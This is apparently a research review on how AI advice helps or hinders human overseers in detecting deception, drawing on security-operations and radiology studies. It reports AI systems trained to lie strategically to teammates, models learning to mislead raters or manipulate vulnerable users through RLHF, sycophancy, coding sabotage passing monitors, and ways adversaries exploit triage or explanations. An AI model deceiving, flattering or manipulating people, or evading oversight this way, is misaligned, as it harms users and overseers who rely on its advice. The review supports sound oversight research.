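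Analysts can fail to act on an alarm even without a flood of alerts, as in a famous case at the US retailer Target in 2013. A new detection system recognized the software that thieves were using to steal customers' card details. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a team in Bangalore picked up the alarm and passed it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The researchers suggest that the security team may have distrusted the tool. Target's staff had also disabled a function that could have deleted the malicious files automatically. Many SOCs do this because they fear that a false alarm will interrupt the business.

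Ndichu and colleagues rate security vendors' evaluations of their own products below peer-reviewed trials in working SOCs. Splunk, which sells software for SOCs, reports in its documentation large reductions in alerts from a method that adds up the risk for each user or computer and raises an alert only when the total passes a threshold, but Ndichu and colleagues found little peer-reviewed evaluation of such products. Huang and Zhu quote a figure from the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, that organizations spend nearly 21,000 hours a year on false alarms at a cost of $1.27 million. Even if that figure is accurate, it covers false alarms from every cause and does not show how many an attacker produced.

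### When AI does the first sorting

An AI agent can read every alert, which removes the shortage of analyst time that a flood exploits. The best system that Tsegai and colleagues tested took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert. At that rate, investigating the attacker's 1,700 fake alerts would cost about $185, and six copies of the system could finish in an hour.

The analysts would still have to read whatever the system escalated. In Tsegai and colleagues' test, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from someone scanning a website for hidden pages or weaknesses, and the system escalated 217 of those. That was the right decision, because the scans were part of an intrusion. But scanning takes little effort and happens constantly. At Illinois, it accounted for about 97% of the attacks that the router blocked. If an attacker's 1,700 fake alerts looked like scans and the system escalated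 them at the same rate, about 1,680 would reach the analysts, and the flood would work almost as well as before. A SOC would need to block or group such alerts before the agent passed them on.

The other danger is that the agent closes an alert about a real attack. The five common designs in the same study often did so because their searches had found nothing. When no search returned a record, four of the five closed at least 88% of the attack alerts, even though an empty result may only mean that the agent looked in the wrong place. In both designs that had the agent review its own decision, the review introduced more mistakes than it corrected. One corrected 16 and introduced 79, and the other corrected 25 and introduced 132.

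Tsegai and colleagues' own design demands stronger evidence for closing an alert than for escalating it, and it ran about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one. Its seven misses included one of the only two alerts in which the intruder gained higher privileges on a computer. Two alerts are too few to estimate an error rate, but the overall miss rate of 3.1% may not describe the cases that matter most. These tests mainly used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and newer models may investigate better.

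Software that screens alerts tends to miss the same kinds repeatedly, whereas overloaded analysts who pick alerts at random miss them by chance. An adversary who discovers which kinds the software closes therefore doesn't need to flood the analysts. Researchers have seldom tested for this. In May 2026, Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts. Only nine used real data from a security operations center or a working deployment, and the studies of triage and of language-model tools were "largely without adaptive-adversary evaluation", meaning tests against an attacker who adjusts to the defense. Tsegai and colleagues report no such test either. One exception is R-CAID, a system that traces suspicious activity back to its root cause. Its score fell from 0.99 to 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect, against an attacker who knew how it worked, which suggests that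 resistance is possible.

Another weakness is that software that learns from analysts' decisions may learn to suppress a kind of alert they keep dismissing. Ndichu and colleagues warn that this could create blind spots under an attacker's control. Patton and colleagues described the same trick in 2001, with human staff as the target. The automated version could be harder to undo. Analysts who have learned to ignore an alert can still see it and reconsider, but they may never know about an alert that their software suppressed.

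Attackers' use of AI can also add to analysts' load even when no one intends to flood them. AI has made personalized phishing emails far cheaper to produce, which is likely to lead to more attacks, and even failed attacks can raise alerts. If this increased the example team's daily alerts from 300 to 600, the team could examine only two thirds of them. Grouping would probably help less than it did with the 1,700 fakes, because these alerts would come from many unrelated attackers, any of whom might be about to get in.

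## Misleading the overseer through the AI's advice

When software passes an alert to an analyst, it often adds advice, which may include an answer ("probably an intrusion"), a stated confidence ("92% sure") and an explanation in plain language. Any of the three can mislead the analyst, even when the other two are sound.

A wrong answer does the most direct damage, since the overseer may accept it. A wrong confidence figure misdirects the overseer's attention. For example, an analyst who checks any alert with at least a 1% chance of being real will reasonably close one marked "0.2%", even if the true chance is 5%. An explanation can mislead the overseer about the world, for instance by citing a log entry that does not exist, or about the AI, by giving reasons that played no part in its answer. An *adversarial explanation* is one that somebody has shaped to make a person accept a wrong AI answer.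 An AI agent's request for permission to act is also advice, and it can misdescribe the action that approval would authorize.

Because visible errors reduce the trust that these attacks depend on, much of the research concerns which errors people notice and how they react.

### Errors that cost the AI its influence

An adversary may want people to stop using good advice. In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (2023), Lu, Li and colleagues studied which errors are most likely to have that effect. They asked 225 people to identify birds in photographs with help from an image-recognition model that was normally 96% accurate. Each person gave an answer, saw the model's answer and then gave a final answer.

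The researchers made the model give wrong answers on five of the first 16 photographs. They chose the five at random for some participants, and for others they chose photographs on which people tend to feel confident. The model was right on all of the last ten photographs, so participants who had lost trust in it could only do worse by ignoring it.

People who had seen the model fail on the easy birds later followed its advice less often than people who had seen it fail at random (p = 0.031). They also reported trusting it less, though the evidence for that difference was weaker (p = 0.07). How closely the model's wrong answer resembled the real bird had no clear effect.

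The effect was small, with the choice of photographs explaining about 2% of the variation in how often people followed the model. It had no significant effect on a stricter measure, which counted only the photographs where the person and the model had disagreed at first. Every group saw five errors, so the experiment also cannot show how much those errors reduced reliance compared with seeing none. The direction of the effect still makes sense, because people can see that the AI is wrong on an easy case but can see only that it disagrees with them on a hard one.

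### Explanations altered to steer a decision

A year later, in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin changed the AI's explanations but not its answers. The explanations were lists of scores showing how strongly each detail of a case, such as a person's age or education, counted for or against the AI's answer. Some participants saw scores from two standard tools, LIME and SHAP. Others saw scores the researchers had altered to push participants towards a particular decision. The altered scores still had to support the AI's answer, so the explanation didn't appear to contradict it.

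Nearly 1,200 people each judged 15 cases of one kind, deciding whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a text was biased or toxic. In the income task, the altered explanations pushed people to say that men earned more than $50,000 and women did not. In the reoffending task, they pushed people to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not.

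Li and Yin measured the effect by comparing participants' errors across groups. A fair judge of reoffending, for example, is equally likely to make a false positive error, wrongly predicting that a defendant will reoffend, for Black and white defendants. The altered explanations widened the gap in false positives in the income and reoffending tasks (p < 0.05), and perhaps in the toxicity task (p < 0.1). In the bias task, they widened the gap in false negatives, or missed cases, instead (p < 0.01). Two measures across four tasks give eight comparisons, but chance alone would seldom produce three clear results among them.

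Participants rated the altered explanations as just as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the real ones. This suggests that they did not notice the changes, although the researchers did not ask them about tampering. *Are You Sure?*, a study of deception through AI agents, measured awareness more directly. Its 303 participants worked through nine realistic scenarios in fields such as health care and software development, and only 8.6% of them perceived the attacks. In some scenarios, experts in the field were more susceptible than other participants.

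Li and Yin also used altered explanations to push people towards the decision most likely to be correct. Accuracy rose in three of the four tasks. In the toxicity task, people were already more than 80% accurate and had little room to improve. The explanations helped people even though they did not honestly describe how the model had reached its answer. This benefit may not last, since a doctor who learned that the hospital had rewritten the AI's explanations to steer its staff might well stop reading them.

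### The trust miscalibration gap

Lists of scores are crude compared with the fluent explanations that a language model can write. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested such explanations in *When AI Persuades*.

They consider an adversary who can change how an AI explains its answers but not the answers themselves, for instance through software that sits between the model and the user's screen. Such an adversary has to wait for the model to make a mistake, and then tries to keep the user from noticing. To measure success, Fan and colleagues define the *trust miscalibration gap*:

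> gap = average trust with the adversarial explanation − average trust with the benign explanation

In the experiment, the adversarial explanations always defended wrong answers and the benign ones always defended right answers. The gap is people's trust in the wrong answers minus their trust in the right ones. It would be large and negative if people could tell the two kinds of explanation apart. A gap of zero means they trust both kinds of answer equally, and a positive gap means they trust the wrong ones more. The name can be confusing because a gap of zero is already a bad result.

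The 205 participants, recruited from a US university and an online work platform, each saw 40 multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from medicine to law. Each question came with an answer from the AI and a short explanation. Thirty of the 40 answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave their main reason for the rating.

| Average trust (1 to 7) | Wrong answers | Right answers |
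|---|---|---|
| All ratings | about 4.4 | about 4.8 |
| Reason given: the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Reason given: own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Reason given: general view of AI | 4.03 | 3.98 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Medium questions | 4.79 | about 4.9 |
| Hard questions | 4.73 | about 4.5 |

Fan and colleagues emphasize the second row, where participants trusted wrong and right answers almost equally. This row covers the roughly 65% of ratings for which participants gave the explanation as their reason. But one would expect the smallest difference in trust here, because people who recognize a wrong answer can say that they relied on their own knowledge, which removes their low ratings from the comparison. Across all ratings, right answers scored 0.37 points higher, a small difference on a seven-point scale.

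The experiment also had no condition in which people saw a wrong answer without an explanation. It shows that people had trouble telling good explanations from bad ones, but not how much trust the bad explanations added, since people might have trusted the wrong answers alone nearly as much.

On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers 1.3 points less than right ones, but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more (p = 0.009). This may be because exam writers choose wrong options to tempt people who don't know the answer. People also trusted wrong answers more than right ones in health (5.10 against 4.76) and business (5.07 against 4.56), while in law, history and mathematics they trusted wrong answers at least a point less. A doctor would find many of the health questions easy, so the health result may not apply to doctors who use AI advice in hospitals.

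The explanations that earned the most trust resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. Flattery and emotional appeals earned less. This overall pattern is more reliable than the researchers' ranking of particular styles, because they combined the elements in 126 ways and each combination received only about 45 ratings for wrong answers and 15 for right ones. In the top-ranked combination, trust in wrong answers was 0.91 points above trust in right ones, but even if all 126 were equally persuasive, chance could plausibly produce a gap that large in one of them.

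### Who was most affected

Participants with some college education or less rated wrong answers only 0.19 points below right ones, compared with nearly 0.6 points for those with a bachelor's or master's degree. The gap was 0.14 points for participants aged 18 to 24 and about 0.6 for those aged 45 to 64. Many of the younger and less educated participants were probably the same people, because 84 of the 205 participants were under 25 and some were students. It is therefore unclear from these separate comparisons whether age or education mattered more.

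Fan and colleagues also count people who trusted AI strongly at the start among the most vulnerable. These participants rated their trust in wrong answers at 4.61 on average, higher than other groups did. But they rated their trust in right answers at 5.78. The researchers measure discrimination by the gap between the two (wrong minus right), and at −1.17 this group was the best of the trust groups at telling right from wrong. Trust in wrong answers is a better guide than the gap to how many wrong answers people would accept, so it matters more when an adversary needs only one acceptance.

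The level of trust is itself only a rating. Participants did not choose an answer themselves, and a wrong rating had no consequences for them. People's stated trust can differ considerably from their behaviour, as it did in Skitka's flight simulator. Someone who rates an explanation at 4 might accept the answer, check it or ignore it.

The experiment was also unusual because the AI was wrong three quarters of the time, and average trust fell from 4.9 to 4.5 over the 40 questions. Few people would keep using an adviser that was wrong so often. People who usually get good advice may be more likely to trust a wrong answer.

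### An AI teammate that lies

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) measured trust by how people acted on it. In a laboratory, 25 teams of three university students each played 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. In each round, the players answered alone, saw the AI's answer and discussed the question. Each player then divided points among the three humans and the AI. The team scored the points its players had placed on whoever was right, and everyone learned the correct answer before the next round.

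For the first ten rounds, the AI assistant answered honestly and was right 75% of the time. In the last 15, it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose, and nobody had told the players that it might. Twelve teams played with a version that used a simple formula to predict the players' trust, and the other 13 with a version trained to predict trust from data on how people play the game.

Teams scored lower in the last 15 rounds than predicted from their first ten. The drop was statistically significant with the version that learned from data (p < 0.01) but not with the formula version (p = 0.12). Papernotes' *Learning to Lie*, an online summary of the revised paper, gives the drops as 24% and 15%, respectively.

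No team played all 25 rounds with an honest AI, so tiredness or harder questions could explain some of the fall, but they seem unlikely to be the main cause. Where Musaffar and colleagues report question difficulty, the mix of easy and hard questions barely changed, and average accuracy on them did not fall.

The 24% is harder to interpret because teams would have scored lower even if the AI had merely stopped helping. Average accuracy on the questions was only about 44%, so an assistant that was right 75% of the time was a great help. The comparison shows how much worse a lying assistant was than a good one, but not whether the teams would have done better with no assistant.

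The players put fewer and fewer points on the AI's answers as the attack continued, especially with the version that had learned from data. But by the time they distrusted the AI, they had already lost many of the points. They also didn't learn to rely more on their best human player, so they gained little from abandoning the AI.

Handing the decision to another AI would not have solved the problem. The researchers gave four language models records of the games, including each player's past results and the team's discussion, and had the models divide the points. All four scored significantly less during the attack. The scores of the two models that reason step by step, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, fell the most, partly because they were the highest before the attack began. All four models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

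### How deception uses up trust

The formula version of the attack relied on a model of trust that Musaffar and colleagues adapted from earlier work on humans and robots. It treats a person's trust in an adviser as a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the adviser's record:

> mean trust = (1 + a × successes) / (2 + a × successes + b × failures)

The weights a and b measure how strongly the person reacts to good and bad advice. Before any experience, mean trust is 1/2. If a and b are both 1, the formula is Laplace's rule of succession.

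Suppose bad advice counts twice as much as good, so a = 1 and b = 2. After 8 successes and 1 failure, mean trust is 9/12, or 0.75. After 8 successes and 4 failures, it is 9/18, or 0.50, the same as for an adviser with no track record, even though this adviser has been right two times out of three.

Trust also recovers slowly. An adviser with 8 successes and no failures has a mean trust of 0.90. One failure lowers it to 0.75, and the adviser then needs 18 more successes to get back to 0.90. An adviser that often deceives people therefore destroys its influence over them. The more they trusted it, the more good advice it needs to make up for each lie they discover.

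This gives overseers some protection, but only if they discover the lies. Of the 12 pieces of advice in the example, 4 were deceptive. If the overseer discovers only one of these and counts the other three as good advice, they see 11 successes and 1 failure, and mean trust is 12/15, or 0.80, instead of 0.50. In the trivia game, everyone learned the right answer within minutes. An analyst who wrongly closes a real alert on the AI's advice may never learn of the mistake, which then counts in the AI's favour. Musaffar and colleagues point out that their attack also needed quick, clear feedback, because the program had to know who had been right. Slow feedback would have hampered their attacker as well as the players, although an adversary with a simpler plan might not need quick feedback.

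The protection also comes too late if the attacker needs only one decision. For example, a thief who gets one large payment approved no longer needs the overseer's trust.

A long good record might weaken the protection further. After 98 successes, the formula gives a mean trust of 0.99, and one failure lowers it only to 0.97. But the reliance formula from Fan and colleagues' earlier simulations gives more weight to recent results. Under that formula, one bad result lowers reliance from 0.85 to 0.71 even after a very long run of good advice, almost to the point where the person stops following the AI. The trivia experiment does not show which formula is closer to the truth, because predictions of the players' trust were about equally accurate whether they used the last few rounds or the whole game.

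Finally, people may keep relying on an adviser they no longer trust. A team that gets more alerts than it can read has to let software choose which ones to show, even if the team distrusts the software.

The formula is only a rough guide. In the 2025 experiment, it predicted how players divided their points less accurately than assuming equal shares did. The revised version of *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model based on cognitive psychology performs not much worse than the one that learned from data.

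The formula treats all failures alike, which is probably a weakness. In the bird experiment by Lu and colleagues, errors on easy cases seemed to reduce trust in the AI more than errors in general. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, people marked down wrong answers to easy questions but not to hard ones. Overseers may therefore lose trust mainly because of errors they could have corrected anyway, and get little warning from errors on hard cases, where they most need the advice.

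### Assistants that learn to win approval

An assistant can mislead its user even without an outside attacker if its training rewards approval. Companies train many assistants partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare or rate the model's answers and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answers they rate highly. Raters can judge only what they can see, so they reward answers that seem right, even if they are wrong.

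Suppose raters approve 90% of correct answers, 60% of wrong answers that sound convincing and 20% of wrong answers that sound clumsy. When the model can answer a question, training pushes it towards the correct answer. When it can't, it can still raise its approval rate from 20% to 60% by sounding more convincing. Training can therefore reward misleading answers even if nobody intends it to and the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

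In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had people judge answers from language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a few minutes for each answer. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 points on programming problems. Some answers supported a false conclusion with invented or selective evidence, and some incorrect programs passed the judges' tests. The judges might have caught more errors with more time, but many overseers also work under time pressure.

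Later that year, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The models learned to manipulate the users who rewarded manipulation, even when these were only 2% of all users, and behaved well towards the rest. Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones, but the result suggests that checking a model's average behaviour could miss this kind of manipulation.

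A milder form appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively agreeable. OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, however, people trusted flattering explanations less than neutral ones, so people may reward flattery in conversation but distrust it in an argument about facts.

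Whether such an assistant counts as an adversary depends on how it behaves after training. Convincing errors survive training because the raters fail to catch them. If the model makes the same errors for every reader, they are ordinary errors by the behavioural test applied earlier to Replit's coding agent. They would count as an attack if the model made them only for people who are unlikely to notice, as Williams and colleagues' models did with their simulated users.

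Even ordinary errors are unusually dangerous for the overseer, because training has removed many of the errors raters could see and left those they could not. An overseer who checks answers the way the raters did will tend to miss the same errors. A different kind of check, such as running a program on cases the raters never tried, is more likely to catch them.

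## When an AI assistant helps an overseer detect deception

An AI assistant can also expose a deception that the overseer would have believed. It can compare an invoice with every earlier one from the same supplier, or read all of a log that an analyst has time only to skim. The argument that such help protects the overseer has three premises:

1. The assistant notices some deceptions that the overseer misses.
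2. The assistant's errors are independent of the overseer's, so the overseer is as likely to catch a deception that has fooled the assistant as one that has not.
3. The overseer acts on the assistant's warnings.

There is good evidence that assistants notice things people miss. Independence seems to hold only partly, and people often fail to act on warnings.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose an overseer working alone misses 30% of deceptions and an assistant misses 10%. The share that gets past both is

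> share both miss = share the assistant misses × share of those that the overseer also misses

If their errors are independent, the overseer misses 30% of the deceptions that fool the assistant, so 3% get past both. If everything that fools the assistant also fools the overseer, 10% get past both. The difference matters more when an adversary can keep trying. Over ten separate attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 26% at a 3% miss rate and 65% at 10%.

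An overseer who always follows the assistant misses 10% of deceptions, which is far better than the 30% the overseer would miss alone. But the assistant would do as well by itself, so the human adds nothing to detection. An overseer who ignores every warning still misses 30%, however good the assistant is.

These figures assume that the overseer stops every case that either the overseer or the assistant finds suspicious, so their false alarms add up too. If each wrongly suspects 5% of harmless cases, independently of the other, the overseer stops almost 10% of them. A fair test of an assistant therefore has to check that people did not detect more deception merely by becoming more suspicious.

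### A trial in which nobody was deceiving anyone

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomized trials.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström et al., 2026) reports on a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, AI software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them look for cancers. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it (p = 0.031), which cut the share missed by about a quarter. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got the all-clear, so the radiologists did not find more cancers simply by flagging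 more healthy women.

*Interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, were also slightly rarer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 without it), but chance could easily explain the difference.

The trial measured what radiologists did with the software's help, so a warning they ignored would not have raised the detection rate. The trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the software detecting cancers and how much from radiologists spending more of their time on the riskier mammograms. Cancers don't adapt to the software, but an adversary who knew what it rates as low risk could alter an image to resemble that, so that only one radiologist would look at it.

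### Help with false claims and suspicious emails

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online and an AI system to judge whether 1,918 sentences by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The system searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, and rated each sentence and its own confidence in that rating. It did better than the people, except on the 280 sentences where it was least confident.

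| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 | Accuracy on the 280 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone (majority vote) | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people rating the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people rating the 280 using evidence it found | 91.3% | – |

The best arrangement, which showed people the search results and quotations but not the AI's own rating, cut the error rate from 12.3% to 8.7%. When people also saw the AI's rating, reasons and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. The evidence alone helped them when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. But the benefit faded as people got better at the task, and eventually even the evidence alone stopped helping. The false sentences were also a model's mistakes, not sentences written to get past a checker.

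An assistant can be useful even where it is often wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an AI model had low confidence on 122 items and got 76 of them wrong. One kind of help from the model raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 items it got right (p = 0.006). The 5.3-point rise on the other 76 could be chance. The paper treats this difference as a sign of overreliance, because people often adopted the AI's wrong answers. But the help did no measurable harm on those items, so most of the people who adopted wrong answers would presumably have been wrong anyway.

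The evidence about phishing is thinner. *PiMRef* (2025) tested software that highlights who an email claims to be from and what it asks the reader to do. Only 20 people took part, and half of them saw the software's explanations. All five phishing emails posed as invitations from conferences or journals, and all five genuine emails were account-security notices. A participant could have scored 100% by rejecting every invitation and accepting every security notice, so the experiment is a poor guide to how much such explanations would help with a real inbox.

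### What analysts use assistants for

Researchers know more about how analysts in security operations centers use AI than about whether it helps them catch attacks. Dropzone AI reports that AI help made analysts 22% to 29% more accurate and 45% to 61% faster in a Cloud Security Alliance study of 148 people. This would be direct evidence of benefit, but Dropzone AI sells AI agents for this work, so it is not an ideal source.

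*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% were about computer commands, usually what a command did, and 22% asked for help with writing. According to SecurityBrief UK, only 4% asked for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious. GPT-4 had no access to the company's systems, so it could explain a strange command but could not point out one that the analyst had overlooked. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 892 Reddit posts, where security practitioners described using language models mostly to support their own decisions and rarely letting them act alone.

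Other assistants can search for evidence themselves. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that two of the researchers built while working as analysts in a university's security operations center (SOC). It searched the logs, looked up suspicious addresses and drafted a report. Over about three months, six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts. They kept at least some of its text in 98 of their final reports but agreed with its verdict in only 72.

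Most of the disagreements came from the assistant's caution. It labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from a single rule, which fires on a kind of network tunnel that students at the university commonly set up. The analysts had this local knowledge, which the assistant lacked.

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the assistant saved its three most frequent users 30% to 50% of their time, based partly on what those users said. However, nobody independently checked how many attacks the analysts missed with or without it. The assistant ran on small models that fit on a single machine, so a security operations center using the leading models of 2026 might get better verdicts.

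### Whether the same things fool both

An AI assistant can catch more than a person does and still miss many of the same things. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* provides a rough test of this with British data. Researchers ran Google's software on 115,973 mammograms and followed the women for 39 months. The software detected 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each image. But it detected only 25.0% of the interval cancers, which screening had missed. If its errors had been independent of the radiologists', it should have detected about 54% of those too.

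Some of those cancers were probably not yet visible, so no reader could have found them. The overlap in missed cancers may also vary between programs. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that Transpara, the software in the Swedish trial, correctly classifies about half of interval cancers. A program that finds a quarter of the cancers radiologists missed is well worth having, but the British result still suggests that the software and the radiologists tended to miss the same cancers.

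The fact-checking experiment shows a similar overlap. Judging from the published scores, the AI's error rate was about 8% on the sentences it was confident about and 39.5% on the rest. People's error rate rose too, from about 18% to 28.7%. If their errors were independent of the AI's, their error rate would have been the same on both groups of sentences, but some sentences are hard for anyone to check.

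Training an assistant on overseers' past decisions can increase the overlap between its errors and theirs. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a triage system that learns from analysts' past decisions. When tested against later decisions by analysts at the same company, the system escalated every threat in three of the four tests and 80.7% in the fourth. But if the analysts had wrongly dismissed an attack, the system would have scored better by dismissing it too.

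The overseer can also lose independence by reading the assistant's answer first. In the study by Banstola and colleagues, no analyst called an alert malicious after the assistant had called it harmless. The assistant may have been right every time, but the analysts' agreement is weak evidence of that because they had its report in front of them when they decided.

An adversary can make the overseer and the AI assistant more likely to make the same mistakes by giving both the same false evidence. In 2019, Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues used AI to add tumours to some CT scans of lungs and remove them from others, and the altered scans deceived both radiologists and a cancer-screening program. In a 2021 study by Zhou and colleagues, altered mammograms misled diagnostic software, and radiologists recognized only some of the alterations.

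An alteration too faint for people to see may fool only the software, but a realistic fake tumour should fool people too, because a good diagnostician who sees a tumour will report one. Better diagnosis does not help against such a fake, so somebody has to notice that the scan is not genuine.

The Radiological Society of North America's announcement *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a test of whether radiologists can detect AI-generated X-rays. Seventeen radiologists from six countries looked at a mix of real and AI-generated images. Hall's *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (2026) reports that only seven noticed that some images were AI-generated when the researchers at first asked only about image quality. Once the radiologists knew there were fakes, they classified 75% of the images correctly on average. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can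 identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports a similar result from a separate study.

Four AI models did about as well as the radiologists. On the X-rays ChatGPT had generated, the models scored between 57% and 85%, and individual radiologists between 58% and 92%. These scores don't show whether the models and the radiologists missed the same images. If a radiologist and a model each miss 25% of fakes, the share that both miss could be anything from zero to 25%, and it would be about 6% if their errors were independent.

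People and software may well miss some of the same fakes. The fakes tended to look too perfect, with overly smooth bones and overly symmetrical lungs. If people and software both rely on such signs, a better image generator will make the fakes harder for both to detect. But GPT-4o, which had made the images, recognized considerably more of them than the Google and Meta models did, possibly because it detects traces that a radiologist would not see.

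Independent errors also give less protection against an adversary who can test deceptions beforehand. Suppose the adversary has a copy of the assistant and sends only deceptions that the copy accepts. The assistant then misses all of them instead of 10%. Even if its errors are independent of the overseer's, 30% get past both, the same share as with no assistant.

### Whether the overseer acts on a warning

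A correct warning doesn't help if the overseer dismisses it. *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026) studied more than 100 developers and found that 94% missed an AI assistant's sabotage. Of those who had a monitor to warn them, 56% still accepted the code.

Suppose the overseer in the earlier example dismissed 56% of the warnings about deceptions they would otherwise have missed. Working alone, the overseer misses 30 of 100 deceptions. With independent errors, the assistant flags 27 of those 30, but the overseer dismisses about 15 of the warnings and misses about 18 deceptions in total, instead of the 3 they would miss if they accepted every warning. If everything that fools the assistant also fools the overseer, the total is about 21, so independence makes little difference when people dismiss that many warnings.

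Dismissing a warning can be the right decision, though. In the study by Banstola and colleagues, analysts removed the recommended action from 34 of their 108 reports, including 10 of the 30 in which the assistant had called the activity malicious. In two of those ten cases, somebody had already taken the action. In seven others, the analysts decided the activity was harmless. The researchers judged one of the seven to be a clear mistake by the assistant and thought the other six could have been decided either way. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked the traffic. Requiring analysts to obey every warning would have wasted effort on some of these alerts, but without an independent check nobody can be sure that all seven were harmless.

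People seem more willing to use an assistant's findings when they can check them quickly. The university's assistant at first reported its search results only as text, and analysts used it on just three alerts in the first four weeks. After the researchers made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, analysts used it on 105 alerts over the next nine weeks. Growing familiarity may explain part of the increase. But the screenshots gave analysts a good reason to trust the search results, because the model could produce only text and so could not have invented an image. They would not protect against an adversary who had planted false information on the page.

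An organization can also stop individuals from dismissing warnings on their own. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so their first judgements were independent of it. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement outperformed conventional reading.

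Each false warning then takes up several people's time, but many practitioners would accept that. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres (SOCs), and a majority thought that language models should lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to humans. They worried most about relying on the software too much and missing an attack.

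But more false alarms also make the cry-wolf effect more likely. Better software can reduce false alarms, though it may be slower. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) cut the false-positive rate of automated triage from 24.9% to 14.2% by dividing the work among several AI agents, but each alert took more than three times as long to process.

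## When an AI assistant makes an overseer easier to deceive

An assistant that detects more deceptions than its user can still make that user easier to deceive. If an adversary fools the assistant, the user may follow its wrong advice. A filter that removes nearly all attacks may leave its user unprepared for one that gets through. People who let software do the checking for years may lose the ability to do it themselves. Researchers have run many experiments on wrong advice but few on rare attacks, and have hardly begun to measure the loss of skill.

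### When deferring does harm

Take again the overseer who misses 30% of deceptions alone and the assistant that misses 10%, and suppose that an adversary finds a way to make the assistant miss 60%. The overseer follows the assistant in 80% of cases, with no sense of when it is wrong, and decides alone in the other 20%:

> share missed = share deferred × assistant's miss rate + share decided alone × overseer's miss rate
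>
> 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%

The overseer now misses nearly twice as many deceptions as before getting the assistant. Without the attack, the same habit would lower the miss rate from 30% to 14%.

Deferring does harm only when the assistant under attack is worse than the person at detecting deception. If the attack raised the assistant's miss rate to 25%, the overseer would miss 26% of deceptions, which is much worse than 14% but still better than working alone. The effect also depends on how many adversaries can carry out the attack. If some can push the assistant's miss rate to 60% and the rest cannot affect it, deferring still reduces missed deceptions on average until the capable adversaries are behind more than 40% of the deceptions. Even below that share, deferring may increase the total money lost if the capable adversaries also target the largest sums.

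The example's assumption that people defer 80% of the time is realistic. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians disagreed with the AI on 499 images of ears and accepted its diagnosis for 79.2% of them. When they deferred, their final diagnosis was correct 95.9% of the time. But nobody was attacking that software, and the example assumes that people defer blindly. Experiments with wrong advice measure how well professionals can tell when to resist it.

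### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older radiology experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which produced the most dramatic figures. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to establish the product's credibility and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

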